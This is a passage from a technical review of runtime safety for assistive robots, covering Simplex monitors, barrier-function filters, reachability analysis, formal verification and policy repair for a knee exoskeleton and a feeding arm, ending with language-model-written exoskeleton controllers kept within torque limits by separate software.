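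The allowance for the wearer's muscles is the least certain number in this calculation. In *Identification of Hip and Knee Joint Impedance During the Swing Phase*, van der Kooij, Fricke and colleagues (2021) pushed on the thighs of nine able-bodied people as they walked and estimated a knee stiffness of 0 to 3.5 N m per radian. Even at the top of that range, a knee 0.25 radians off its course resists with less than 1 N m. Nearly all of the 10 N m is therefore an allowance for active muscle and spasm, and that allowance has to be based on measurements of people like the intended wearer.

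A loaded leg has a different recoverable set. A fallback controller that uses the motor alone must take over before the knee reaches the 16-degree bend calculated earlier, and sooner still if the knee is already bending. A strong mechanical brake enlarges the set. The monitor uses the foot sensor to determine which set applies.

Larger safety margins also make the monitor interrupt good assistance more often. Miller and colleagues show that even an exact recoverable set can rule out harmless commands, because the untrusted controller may recover from states that the fallback controller cannot. They trained a neural network to do the switching instead. It caused no safety violations in their tests and often used the untrusted controller at least 50% more than the conventional monitors did. Their theorem guarantees safety for the optimal switching rule, but training may not find that rule.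 The networks also had about 530,000 to 2.1 million parameters, so they lack the main advantage of Simplex, which is a monitor small enough to verify.

### Reachability analysis and Lyapunov functions

A braking formula is enough for one hinge, but an arm or a multi-joint exoskeleton usually needs reachability analysis. This computes every state the device could reach under the fallback controller, given any disturbance within stated bounds. Abate, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions*, do this while the system is running. At each update, their algorithm

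1. reads the current state and the desired command;
2. computes a region that contains every state the command could lead to;
3. computes a series of regions that contain every state the fallback controller could reach from there;
4. allows the command only if all the regions in the series are safe and the last one lies inside a small set that the engineers have already proved safe.

The calculation took about 1 millisecond of each 100-millisecond update on a spacecraft test platform that a person steered with a joystick. That would fit within Device A's 10-millisecond policy period but would take up a whole cycle of its torque loop. For a single knee, simulating one stop from the worst case is enough to cover all the others, because the worst case always combines the angle nearest the limit, the highest speed and the strongest push from the wearer.

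A Lyapunov function can establish a recoverable set without simulation. Suppose Device A's fallback controller acts as a spring and damper that pull the knee to a resting angle 0.3 radians (17 degrees) short of the limit. With e as the distance from the resting angle, a stiffness of 100 N m per radian and a damping of 6 N m per radian per second, the energy of the leg and the virtual spring is

V = ½ × 0.5 × ω² + ½ × 100 × e²

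Without outside torque, V changes at a rate of −6ω², so it never increases. The knee cannot reach its limit with less than ½ × 100 × 0.3² = 4.5 J, so every state below 4.5 J is recoverable. The largest torque the controller needs in any of those states is 39 N m, which the motor can supply.

The proof is simple, but the set is smaller than it could be. It allows speeds up to 4.2 radians per second at the resting angle, while full braking could stop the leg from a speed of 6.9 radians per second. A steady 10 N m push from the wearer moves the resting angle 0.1 radians closer to the limit and reduces the safe energy from 4.5 J to 2 J. These figures do not include the delay.

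Engineers can automate the search for such a function when the equations of motion and the limits are linear, as Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. Nonlinear systems, which include most legs and arms, have no equally direct method.

### Neural Simplex

In the original Simplex design, the fallback controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. Neural Simplex returns control to the policy and retrains it. While the fallback controller runs the device, the policy continues to propose commands. A simulation tests what each command would have done, and training penalises those that would have taken the device out of the recoverable set.

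Phan and colleagues compared two ways of training a policy to balance a simulated pendulum. In one, a safe command replaced each unrecoverable command, and the policy learned from the replacement. In the other, the policy learned from its own unrecoverable command, with a large penalty attached. They tested each policy from 1,000 random starting positions. With each of two learning algorithms, the policy trained on replacements produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs, and the penalised policy in none. This supports the argument Zhang and colleagues made about energy limits, that a filter used during training can keep a policy from learning from its mistakes.

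Retraining does not weaken the safety proof, because the proof assumes nothing about the policy. Retraining may still be a poor choice for a worn device. The simulation has to predict how the wearer's leg would have responded, and a policy that changes during the day can feel unfamiliar to someone who has learned to walk with it.

### Black-Box Simplex

Hobbs and colleagues describe two approaches to the fallback controller. One requires engineers to verify it thoroughly, along with the monitor and the switch. The other makes no assumption about it. Formal guarantees are possible with both. Black-Box Simplex takes the second approach. An unverified backup controller extends each policy command into a complete plan for reaching safety, which the monitor then simulates. If the plan is safe, the monitor stores it and sends the policy's command to the device. If the plan is unsafe or the check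 takes too long, the device follows the plan stored earlier.

Suppose Device A's knee is 14 degrees from its limit and moving toward it at 4 radians per second, and the policy requests 20 N m in the same direction. Each plan applies the requested torque for 10 milliseconds and then brakes fully. If the wearer pushes with 10 N m and we ignore motor delay, the leg needs 12.6 degrees to stop, so the monitor accepts the plan. After 10 milliseconds, 11.5 degrees remain, and the policy requests another 20 N m. The new plan needs 15.7 degrees, so the monitor rejects it and starts the braking stored from the first plan, which needs only 10.1 degrees.

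A fixed list of torques is risky on a leg. The stored braking lasts 77 milliseconds because it allows for the wearer's push. If the wearer relaxes as braking begins, the leg stops after 58 milliseconds, and the remaining torque drives it backwards at about 1.5 radians per second. A plan for Device A should therefore store a rule that adjusts the torque to the measured speed.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that Black-Box Simplex is safe if the device starts with a safe plan and the monitor accepts only plans that remain safe forever. They tested it on simulated F-16s that used neural networks to avoid one another. In a test with three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other under the networks alone, while Black-Box Simplex kept all three at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required 1,500. In a separate simulation of seven robots, checking a plan under uncertainty took about 2 milliseconds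 on a laptop.

For Device A, a verified fallback controller is simpler because one joint needs only a few fallback actions. Black-Box Simplex suits Device B better. The arm's path back from the user's mouth depends on where the user's head and hands are, and the 10 Hz policy leaves up to 100 milliseconds for a check. The plan also has an obvious safe end state, with the arm retracted and still.

### Switching back and torque jumps

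The monitor needs a stricter condition for returning control to the learned policy than for taking it away. Otherwise, a policy that repeats its mistake will lose control again immediately. If each mistake and each correction took 30 milliseconds, Device A would shake the leg about 17 times a second, even though the knee stayed in the recoverable set.

Phan and colleagues propose two conditions for returning control to the learned policy. The monitor can simulate the policy for some time ahead and return control only if the policy would not trip the monitor again, or it can wait until the device is well inside the boundary. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor similarly returns control once the system is both safe and stable. *SOTER on ROS* (2020) presents a robot software framework with safe switching in both directions.

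Simulating the policy on Device A requires predicting what the wearer will do, so a distance margin is more dependable. The monitor could return control to the policy once the knee has been at least 5 degrees outside the trip distance for half a second. After three trips in a minute, it could keep the fallback controller active until the wearer is seated.

The choice of return condition does not affect whether the system stays in the recoverable set, because the monitor can always switch again. Phan and colleagues therefore say that the choice does not affect safety, but each switch can jolt the wearer. If the policy is pushing with 35 N m when the fallback controller brakes with 40 N m, the torque changes by 75 N m. At a cuff 0.20 metres from the knee, the force changes from 175 N in one direction to 200 N in the other.

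Spreading this change over 20 milliseconds would soften the jolt but add 4.5 degrees to the stopping distance at 4 radians per second. The fallback controller should therefore brake at once near a joint limit. When there is more time, for example after the policy stops sending commands to a leg at rest, the controller can start from the last torque and change it gradually. The return to the policy can always be gradual. At the earlier rate limit of 200 N m per second, the policy's torque takes 175 milliseconds to rise from zero to 35 N m. A policy that uses recent readings should keep receiving them while the fallback controller is active, so that it does not resume with old information.

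### A layered design on a real device

Van der Kooij and colleagues built a device in which several cut-offs work together. A motor fixed to a treadmill frame pushes the walker's thigh through two carbon-fibre rods. The device has five layers of protection. The angles in the table are motor angles.

| Layer | Threshold | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Motion limiter | 4.71 rad/s, 500 rad/s² or 1.22 rad (70°) | Holds speed and acceleration to their limits; slows the motor near the angle limit and blocks outward motion beyond it |
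| Software cut-off | 1.31 rad (75°), 6.28 rad/s or 120 N m | Motor switches off |
| Drive cut-off | 1.34 rad (77°) | Motor drive switches the motor off |
| Emergency buttons | Press by the walker or the experimenter | Motor switches off |
| Safety harness | Fall | Harness catches the walker |

The software thresholds are slightly wider than the limiter's so that a small overshoot does not turn the motor off. If the limiter failed while the motor was turning at 4.71 radians per second, the motor would reach the software cut-off 19 milliseconds after passing 1.22 radians, and the drive cut-off 6 milliseconds later. The control software runs 1,000 times a second, so it would run several times in those 6 milliseconds and could turn the motor off before the drive did.

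Three of the five layers switch the motor off. This is reasonable for an able-bodied person who is wearing a harness and can stand on the other leg. On Device A, the same cut-offs would have to apply the brake whenever the foot carries weight.

The thresholds also work only if each layer reacts quickly enough. *A Hierarchical FSM–BT Control Architecture for a Passive/Active Rehabilitation Exoskeleton* reports an average safety response of 71.9 milliseconds for its supervisory software, measured in simulation and excluding the time a real motor would need. A knee moving at 4 radians per second travels more than 16 degrees in that time. Such software can manage a therapy session, but the monitor for Device A's knee has to run in the torque loop. Its trip angle also has to be set using the longest delay rather than the average.

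### Making the layers independent

Separate layers give little protection if one fault can disable them all. Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) point out in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* that even a formally verified safety program can still fail because of errors in the operating system, communication software or processor it relies on. So they designed the hardware and software together to keep the system working through such faults. They tested the design by injecting faults into the controller of an inverted pendulum, and also applied it to a cardiac pacemaker.

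Many research exoskeletons lack this separation. The hip exoskeleton in *Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human-Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation* (2026) runs its policy on a Raspberry Pi 5, a general-purpose computer that cannot guarantee when a program will run. A monitor on the same computer could miss its deadline whenever the policy or another program kept the processor busy. Device A's monitor and fallback controller should run on their own small processor, which also takes over if the policy's computer stops responding.

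Moving the fallback controller to a second processor takes time. The prototype in *An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance* took up to 5 milliseconds to detect a failed unit, start the fallback function on another and restore its stored values. A 5-millisecond delay would use up all the time Device A allows for sensing and computing, so its fallback controller should run continuously, with its next command always ready.

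The policy and the monitor also need separate sensors. If they share an angle sensor that slips by 10 degrees, the policy may drive the knee too far without the monitor detecting it. At 4 radians per second, Device A's monitor would then trip about 5 degrees from the true limit instead of 15.5. A second sensor of the same type may fail for the same reason, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor. Device A could compare its joint sensor with motion sensors on the thigh and shin, and switch to the fallback controller if they disagree by more than a few degrees. The fallback controller would then need a response that works without a trusted angle, such as applying the brake.

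The monitor also needs its own power supply, with enough stored energy to complete a safe stop after the main battery fails. Device A's brake engages when power is lost, so it depends on neither supply.

The last requirement concerns which people and programs can change the limits. *Design and Development of an Upper Limb Rehabilitative Robot with Dual Functionality* describes an arm exoskeleton whose limits on position, speed, force and torque are easy to change from its user interface. Therapists need to adjust such limits because patients differ, but an accidental change could remove the protection. On Device A, the policy's computer should be able to read the limits but never change them. A therapist could set the wearer's joint limit through a separate, password-protected connection, and the monitor would calculate the trip angle from that limit.

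### What engineers have verified so far

Formal verification proves mathematically, usually with software that checks each step, that a design meets a requirement for every possible input. Nobody appears to have published a formal verification of the safety code in an exoskeleton, a powered prosthesis or a rehabilitation robot. The closest examples come from surgery, aviation and robot-assisted dressing.

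The best precedent is an experimental robot for surgery at the base of the skull, whose control algorithm pushes back when the surgeon moves the tool towards a forbidden region. In *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm*, Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues analysed this algorithm with a logic that covers both software decisions and continuous motion. They proved that it was unsafe in general and described exactly what could go wrong. They then designed a new algorithm and proved it safe with a tool called KeYmaeraD. Device A needs something similar, because it also has to stop a moving part at a boundary while a person pushes on it.

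The slides for *Towards Zero Defect Surgical Robot Systems* list another verified component, the code that passes data between parts of a surgical robot's software. The proof guarantees that the data arrives fresh and uncorrupted. An error in such code could give Device A's monitor an angle from one moment and a speed from another, causing a wrong trip decision even if the monitor's formula is correct.

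NASA researchers have verified Simplex itself. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used the theorem prover PVS to reduce the safety of the whole system to three smaller proofs:

- The system starts in a safe state, with either the monitor's condition or the fallback controller's starting condition satisfied.
- The untrusted controller keeps the system safe between checks, and whenever the monitor trips, the fallback controller's starting condition holds.
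- From that condition, the fallback controller keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

They applied this to a drone that must not get too close to the one in front. The proof worked only after they added a maximum time between the monitor's checks, a requirement they discovered during the verification. Their results cover mathematical models of the drones, so a programming error in the flight software could still break the guarantee.

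*Model-Dependent Prosthesis Control with Interaction Force Estimation* (2020) reports testing a controller with a formal stability guarantee on AMPRO3, a powered prosthesis. The guarantee covers the control law but not the code that runs it, and a stable controller can still follow an unsafe trajectory.

Work on dressing robots has concentrated on tasks and requirements. Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, modelled dressing as ten stages with a probability for each transition. They used PRISM and PARAM to derive formulas for risks such as having to abandon the task, which should happen in no more than 10% of attempts. The robot updates the transition probabilities as it works and recalculates the risk. The underlying force control has been tested but not formally verified, so the verification does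 not limit how hard the robot pulls.

Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, translated 146 safety requirements for the same dressing task into 117 precise statements with NASA's requirements tool FRET. To do this, they had to replace vague words with numbers. "Timely" became 5 time steps in one requirement and 30 seconds in another, while "high accuracy" in detecting collisions became a probability of at least 0.9. A detector that just met that requirement could miss one collision in ten, so the envelope would still need force limits. Under another requirement, the robot must stop "immediately" if it loses track of the user. A moving arm cannot stop instantly, so an engineer still has to replace the word with a reaction time and a stopping distance.

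Webster, Western and colleagues checked a robot assistant with formal models, simulation and experiments on a real robot, because each method has weaknesses that the others can expose. *A Deployment Framework for Formally Verified Human Robot Interactions* generates a robot's code from a model that the researchers have already analysed, which reduces the chance that the program differs from the design. The analysis estimates the probability that the robot will complete its task, which is weaker than a proof that the robot never causes harm.

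Ordinary robot software gets much less scrutiny. *Beyond the Control Equations* (2026) found that developers of robot controllers rarely use systematic verification and often rely on informal checks or field tests. When a field test fails, it is hard to tell whether the controller's code, its integration or something else caused the failure.

Device A's monitor can be checked much more thoroughly because its trip rule depends only on angle, speed and whether the foot carries weight. If angle is divided into steps of 0.1 degrees over a 120-degree range, and speed into steps of 0.01 radians per second between −10 and 10, there are about 4.8 million combinations. A computer can compare the code with the formula for every combination in seconds. The delay, the braking torque and the strength of the wearer's muscles still have to be measured.

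## Filtering commands continuously

A Simplex monitor either passes the policy's command unchanged or switches to another controller, whereas a safety filter changes each command only as much as needed to keep the robot within its constraints. If Device B's policy commands too much speed near the face, the filter slows the arm and the meal continues. Smaller corrections also cause smaller jolts. But the filter has to predict how each command it might choose would affect safety, which on a wearable robot depends on what the wearer's muscles do.

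### The barrier condition

Many filters use a control barrier function (CBF), written h. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at the boundary. The filter accepts a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. Close to the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all, so h never drops below zero. A small γ makes the filter act early and gently, while a large one makes it act late and hard.

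In each cycle, the filter solves an optimisation problem:

choose u to minimise |u − u_policy|², subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

The filter passes the policy's command unchanged if it meets the condition, and otherwise replaces it with the nearest command that does. Because acceleration usually changes in proportion to torque, finding that command is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. The humanoid in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) solves one 2,000 times a second, twice the rate of Device A's torque loop. With one motor and one constraint, the filter needs no solver and uses the smaller of the requested torque and the highest allowed torque.

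Finding h is the hard part. In every safe state, at least one command within the motors' limits must satisfy the condition, and Hsu and colleagues report that existing methods find such functions only for restricted classes of system. The mathematics also applies to continuous control, while a real filter holds each command until the next cycle. *Can I join you?* (2026), which applies a CBF filter with hard acceleration limits to humanoid robots, therefore calls the filter a "safety intervention rather than a guarantee".

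### A spoon approaching a face

Suppose Device B has to stop 2 cm in front of the lips and wait for the mouth to open. Let d be the distance from spoon to face, d₀ the 2 cm stopping distance and v the approach speed. With h = d − d₀ and γ = 2 per second, the barrier condition becomes

v ≤ 2(d − d₀)

The arm may move at up to 0.20 metres per second with 10 cm remaining and up to 0.02 metres per second with 1 cm remaining. Covering those 9 cm takes at least 1.2 seconds. The speed limits for contact with the face still apply, and the filter uses whichever limit is lower.

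If the filter updates at the policy's 10 Hz, the arm covers at most 20% of the remaining distance before the next update. Hsu and colleagues' proof requires γ to be less than one divided by the cycle time, which here is 10 per second. With γ at 12, the filter would allow a speed of 1.2 metres per second with 10 cm remaining, and the arm could travel 12 cm before the next update.

An error in d moves the whole boundary. If the camera overestimates the distance by 3 cm, the filter sets the spoon's stopping point 1 cm beyond the lips. The spoon touches the lips at only 0.02 metres per second, but an arm with a stiffness of 1,000 N per metre then presses with up to 10 N, more than the 8 N calculated earlier for the spoon's rim.

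A robust filter subtracts the largest possible error before it calculates the permitted speed. It can also subtract the highest expected speed of the user's head from the permitted speed, in case the head moves towards the spoon.

| What the filter allows for | Permitted speed with 10 cm measured to the stopping point | Where the arm stops, by its own measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 m/s | At the stopping point |
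| 3 cm distance error | 0.14 m/s | 3 cm short |
| Head moving at 0.10 m/s | 0.10 m/s | 5 cm short |
| Both | 0.04 m/s | 8 cm short |

The lost distance matters more than the lost speed. With both allowances, the arm stops with 10 cm measured between spoon and lips, and the true gap could be 13 cm. A user who cannot lean forward gets no food, and if the user does lean in, the filter backs the spoon away because it treats their movement as a collision risk. Better sensing recovers more of this distance than better mathematics. A gripper sensor accurate to 5 mm would cut the allowance for distance error from 3 cm to 0.5 cm, and the filter could stop allowing for head movement once it detects that the user is deliberately leaning in to eat.

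### A knee approaching its limit

Device A's motor changes the knee's speed directly but its angle only indirectly, so h has to include both. If r is the angle left before the limit and ω is the speed towards it, a suitable function is

h = r − ω² / (2a)

which is the remaining angle minus the braking distance. Hobbs and colleagues use an equivalent function for a car approaching a wall. With 40 N m of braking and a 10 N m allowance for the wearer's muscles, a is 60 radians per second squared. Solving the barrier condition for torque gives

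highest allowed torque = 30 × (γh/ω − 1) − 10 N m

With γ at 20 per second and the knee moving at 2 radians per second, the policy may use the motor's full torque at 20 degrees from the limit. At 10 degrees, it may push with only about 2 N m. The filter brakes with 24 N m at 5 degrees and with the full 40 N m at 1.9 degrees. At the same speed, the Simplex monitor, with the margins in its trip rule, would change nothing until about 7 degrees and then apply all 40 N m at once.

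Vianello and colleagues' sit-to-stand exoskeleton solves a similar optimisation in each control cycle. The optimisation limits motor torque, power and speed, and restricts each joint's acceleration so that the joint will not reach its limit within a set time. That time has to be long enough for the joint to stop.

### Reachability, predictive and backup-controller filters

Reachability analysis can find the largest safe region. It treats safety as a game between the controller and the worst possible disturbance. Each state starts with a value equal to its distance from failure. The computer then works backwards in time, lowering a state's value whenever the disturbance could force the system closer to failure despite the controller's best response. States whose value never falls below zero are safe.

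The result restricts the policy as little as possible, but computing it gets much harder with each added variable. On a grid with 100 points per variable, Device A's knee has 10,000 states, while an arm with six joints, each with an angle and a speed, has 10²⁴. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables. A filter that intervenes only at the edge of the region can also make the robot jerk back and forth there. Using the computed value as h in a barrier condition gives smoother corrections.

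A predictive filter plans several steps ahead in every cycle. It looks for the plan whose first command is closest to the policy's among those that avoid every failure state and end in a region already known to be safe. It also keeps the plan far enough from failure states to allow for disturbances.

A backup-controller filter simulates only one plan, in which a fixed backup controller takes over immediately. The smallest value of h along the simulated path measures how safe the current state is. The filter uses this result to adjust the command, whereas Black-Box Simplex, which also simulates a backup plan, only decides whether to accept or reject the command.

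| Filter | What engineers must supply | Main computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | A valid h and a model of how commands change it | A small optimisation each cycle |
| Reachability | A model and bounds on disturbances | A very large calculation in advance |
| Predictive | A model, bounds on disturbances and a safe end region | A full planning problem each cycle |
| Backup controller | A backup controller, a simulation model and a safe end region | One or more simulations each cycle |

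*Applied Safety Critical Control*, a Caltech doctoral thesis (Gurriet, 2020), describes the backup method running on several machines. One was a two-wheeled balancing robot that received commands to drive beyond a one-metre limit. The filter kept the robot upright and within the limit, whereas without it the robot crossed the limit and eventually fell over. The filter ran 800 times a second on the robot's own computer and simulated one second ahead.

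Gurriet also simulated a six-jointed factory arm with a person walking nearby. The filter kept the arm out of every place the person could reach in time, and the arm could always retreat to a closed-off column around its base. The four main calculations together took 82 microseconds on a desktop computer. Repeating them for 100 steps of 10 milliseconds would take about 8 milliseconds, well within Device B's 100-millisecond cycle. The safety rule suits a feeding arm less well, because the arm has to enter the space that the user's head can reach.

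A simulation's accuracy depends on its model, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that model errors matter more the further ahead the simulation runs. As with Simplex, a weak backup controller makes the filter more cautious.

### The virtual guide filter

The most detailed exoskeleton test of this method comes from Gurriet, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Variable Assistance for Lower Body Exoskeletons*. They used the Atalante, which has 12 motorised joints and can walk without crutches. It normally moves the legs along a fixed trajectory. Patients who are regaining muscle function may benefit from doing some of the work themselves, so the researchers let the wearer control the hip and knee of the swinging leg within a band around that trajectory. The barrier function for each joint is

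h = 1 − (distance from planned angle / half-width of band)²

The band's half-width ranges from 0.5 degrees at full assistance to 7.5 degrees at the lowest setting. The backup controller is the one that normally makes the joint follow its trajectory. The filter simulates this controller and multiplies its torque by roughly (1 − h)³, where h is the lowest value on the simulated path. If h is 0.75, with the joint halfway to the edge of the band, the filter applies less than 2% of the backup torque. At the edge, it applies all of it. An extra term damps the motion.

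The researchers measured the largest torques people could produce at each joint and treated the wearer's torque as an unknown disturbance within those limits. Because a larger torque always moves the joint further in the same direction, simulating the two extremes gives bounds on the motion for every torque in between.

They first tested the filter on an empty exoskeleton hanging in the air. The joints stayed inside the band over 30 steps with each band shape. Eight able-bodied people then walked in the device at 0.2 metres per second, with full assistance and with partial assistance (a band of ±4 degrees). They were passive in some trials and tried to follow the planned gait in others. In the results shown for one participant, the joints stayed within the band in every condition. As intended, participants used more energy when they walked actively with partial assistance than when they were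 passive. In a third test, one person repeated the walk at five assistance levels on three consecutive days. Energy use and tracking error both rose as assistance fell.

The band did not keep anyone balanced. As assistance decreased, the operator standing behind the exoskeleton had to help stabilise it. The joints can all stay within their bands while the whole body tips over, because h does not include balance. Gurriet writes in the thesis that this application "is not about safety". The thesis also describes a version that constrains the swinging foot to move forward at least as fast as planned, so that the wearer can take longer steps. Gurriet tested this version on the empty exoskeleton and with a person walking on a treadmill.

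*Encouraging Volitional Pedaling in Functional Electrical Stimulation-Assisted Cycling Using Barrier Functions* (Isaly, Allen and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to a therapy bicycle. The rider pedals freely within a range of speeds. A motor and electrical stimulation of the muscles help as the rider approaches the lower limit, and resistance increases near the upper one.

### Filtering for balance

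Human trials since 2019 have come closer to addressing safety but remain small. *Proactive Stability Augmentation for Voluntary Human Motion* (Yu, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that does include balance. Its barrier function depends on the speed of the body's centre of mass and its position relative to the feet. The filter finds the smallest hip torques that satisfy the barrier condition, without prescribing a gait.

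Four people without disabilities wore the hip exoskeleton while leaning and while a treadmill made them slip at random moments. Average muscle effort fell by 41% during leaning and 21% during slips. During slips, participants' bodies also rotated 9% less and they recovered faster. These results suggest that the torque helps, but they do not show that the filter prevents falls in people who would otherwise fall.

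*Human-Centered Stability Augmentation Control for a Hip Exoskeleton* (2026) describes tests of the controller on two people. A Raspberry Pi could run it 300 times a second, but communication with the exoskeleton limited it to 150. The researchers tuned it for each person so that it stayed inactive during steady walking.

Several details weaken the barrier guarantee. The body model has no feet and assumes that the standing foot doesn't slip, which is false during a slip. The device caps torque at 15 N m, so if the optimisation outputs 20 N m, the barrier condition may no longer hold. The software also smooths joint motion with a 71-sample moving average. If that runs at the sensors' 200 readings a second, it delays the signal by about 0.18 seconds, longer than the 0.14 seconds in which a freely falling body drops 10 cm. Device A would need much faster sensing and an optimisation that includes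 its torque limit.

### The wearer inside the loop

The equations for an ordinary robot include every motor. The wearer's muscles also move an exoskeleton, but the controller doesn't control them, so the filter has to be based on some assumption about them.

Gurriet and colleagues treat the wearer as a bounded disturbance, so their guarantee holds for any behaviour within the bound, without predicting intentions. A larger bound makes the filter more restrictive. When Device A's knee is 10 degrees from its limit and moving at 2 radians per second, the filter lets the policy push with 20 N m if it assumes the wearer's muscles do nothing. Allowing for 10 N m from the muscles reduces this to 2 N m, and allowing for 20 N m means the filter has to brake with 15 N m.

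A bound can also be too small if it is based on the greatest torque that someone can produce on purpose. A spasm may exceed that torque, especially in a person with little voluntary control.

Another option is to estimate or learn what the person is doing. Yu and colleagues use a disturbance observer, which compares the measured motion with the motion their model predicts and attributes the difference to the wearer. Its estimate always lags. If a similar observer on Device A corrected 63% of its remaining error every 50 milliseconds, its estimate would still be off by more than 7 N m 50 milliseconds after a sudden 20 N m spasm. The observer also cannot distinguish muscle torque from an outside push. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that estimation errors prevent their filter from guaranteeing that the body stays exactly within the safe region.

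Learned models of behaviour can predict further ahead, and some filters become more cautious when a person deviates from the prediction. But Hsu and colleagues point out that safety can fail whenever someone does something the model gave a low probability. For Device A, this is likely to include falls and spasms, because training data contains few of them.

The stability proof by Chen and colleagues instead treats the wearer as a passive load. This assumption needs no estimate of strength or intention, but it suits only a relaxed limb. A wearer who pushes with 10 N m through 10 degrees adds 1.7 J, more than the 1 J of kinetic energy in Device A's leg moving at 2 radians per second. Passivity also gives no guarantee about where the joint ends up.

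The bounded-disturbance model is the best basis for Device A's hard limits, because engineers can state the bound and test it. A learned model can improve comfort by adjusting assistance well inside those limits. It should not be able to relax the limits, because it is most likely to be wrong when they matter.

### Repairing a policy before use

A filter corrects the same mistake every time the policy makes it, while policy repair tries to remove the mistake from the network. Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023) applied policy repair to a powered ankle prosthesis in *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*. Their network had three hidden layers of 32 units and set the ankle angle based on motion sensors on the leg.

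The method collects a repair set of inputs, some that make the network break a constraint and some that it handles correctly. It then adjusts the weights of one layer so that the network meets the constraint on every input in the set and its outputs stay as close as possible to the original training targets. Each unit in the network is either on or off for a given input, so the problem has both yes-or-no and continuous variables. A solver that handles both can guarantee the constraint for every input in the set, which ordinary retraining cannot.

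Majd and colleagues repaired the network with 150 samples and tested it on 2,000 others. The table shows how many of the test samples that originally broke a constraint met it after the repair.

| Constraint | Repair | Retraining from scratch | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle angle stays within fixed limits | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Ankle angle changes only gradually | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| Ankle avoids certain angles when the thigh is in a certain position | 93% | 76% | 72% |

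Repair made fewer than 0.2% of previously safe samples unsafe. It did much better than retraining only on the conditional constraint, where 7% of violations remained. A healthy person then walked on the prosthesis for 10 minutes, attached to it by a rigid frame around the lower leg. The networks used in this test had been repaired for the first two constraints, and the commands stayed within the limits. The conditional constraint was tested only on recorded data.

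The guarantee covers only the repaired samples. *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics*, by the same researchers, calls the repaired policy "locally safe" and proposes alternating repair with a verifier that searches a whole range of inputs for violations. If that process finishes, the guarantee covers the entire range. However, it may not finish, and repair alone took as long as 10 hours for a layer of up to 256 units.

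Even a complete guarantee would limit only the network's output. The wearer's weight could still push a joint past its limits while the commanded angle stays within them. For a fixed limit on the command, a clamp after the network is simpler than repair and always works. Repair is most useful for complicated rules that a policy breaks often, because fewer violations mean the filter intervenes less often. Engineers would have to repeat the repair every time they retrain the policy.

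### When to filter and when to switch

Filtering works best when the policy is mostly right and the safe region is well understood. The filter can slow a feeding arm that approaches slightly too fast, or reduce the torque on a knee nearing its limit, while letting the robot continue its task.

Switching is better when the filter's own calculation is unreliable. If Device A's angle sensors disagree, the filter cannot reliably calculate how far the knee is from its limit, and an optimised torque based on the wrong angle may be worse than applying the brake. Switching is also better if the optimisation finds no acceptable command or misses its deadline. Some safe states also require an action that adjusting the motor torque cannot produce, such as engaging a mechanical brake.

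Device A should use both the filter and the monitor. The filter can run in the torque loop with its limit set a few degrees inside the monitor's, so that a monitor trip usually means a fault or a broken assumption. When the foot takes weight, the filter must also enforce the minimum support torque. If that minimum conflicts with another limit, the fallback controller should take over.

Device B also needs a time limit. If the user's head stays turned away, the filter can hold the spoon safely in front of the face indefinitely while the policy keeps commanding forward motion. After a few seconds, the monitor should retract the arm and let the user or a carer decide whether to try again.

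## Fitting the envelope to a foundation-model controller

The filters and monitors described so far accept commands from any source, so they work with a foundation-model controller, in which a large pretrained model either moves the robot directly or writes the code that does. Choosing the limits is harder, because such a controller can take on many tasks, and a force that suits one task may be dangerous in another.

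### Exoskeleton programs written by language models

The most direct example is *Recursive Self-Improvement of Exoskeleton Assistance Policies through Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026), in which language models wrote the control programs for an elbow exoskeleton. Each model received a description of the task, the hardware and the control interface. After a trial, the same model read the muscle measurements and the wearer's comments, and either kept its program or revised it. The study compared two GPT models (6-astra and 6-sol) with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3.

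Before a program ran on a person, the system fed it prepared sequences of joint readings and checked its inputs, outputs and running time. These checks catch a program that crashes, hangs or produces invalid numbers. They cannot show how an arm would respond, because the prepared readings stay the same whatever torque the program commands.

During a trial, separate software called the program up to 1,000 times a second. It limited the torque the program could request at each elbow to 9 N m, and the rate of change to 55 N m per second. At that rate, torque takes 0.16 seconds to rise from zero to the cap. The software also checked for program errors, late calculations, late motor readings, motor faults and joint angles outside their limits. If it detected any of these, it stopped calling the program and tried to send the motors a zero-torque command.

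The only participant was a healthy 20-year-old man. He curled a 2 kg dumbbell three times, lifted a 2 kg box from the floor to a table, and carried a 17.5 kg water bag for two steps.

| Task | First programs that let him finish | Problems with the first programs | After one round of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell curls | 2 of 5 | Three kept him from lowering his arm properly; a fourth made lowering difficult | He finished with all five but was highly dissatisfied with three |
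| Box lifting | 5 of 5 | Abrupt or jerky help, or an upward push while he put the box down | He finished with all five and preferred the new versions, though some help was weak or late |
| Water bag | 4 of 5 | Three began to help before he had grasped the bag; one kept helping after he put it down | He finished with all five but was highly dissatisfied with three |

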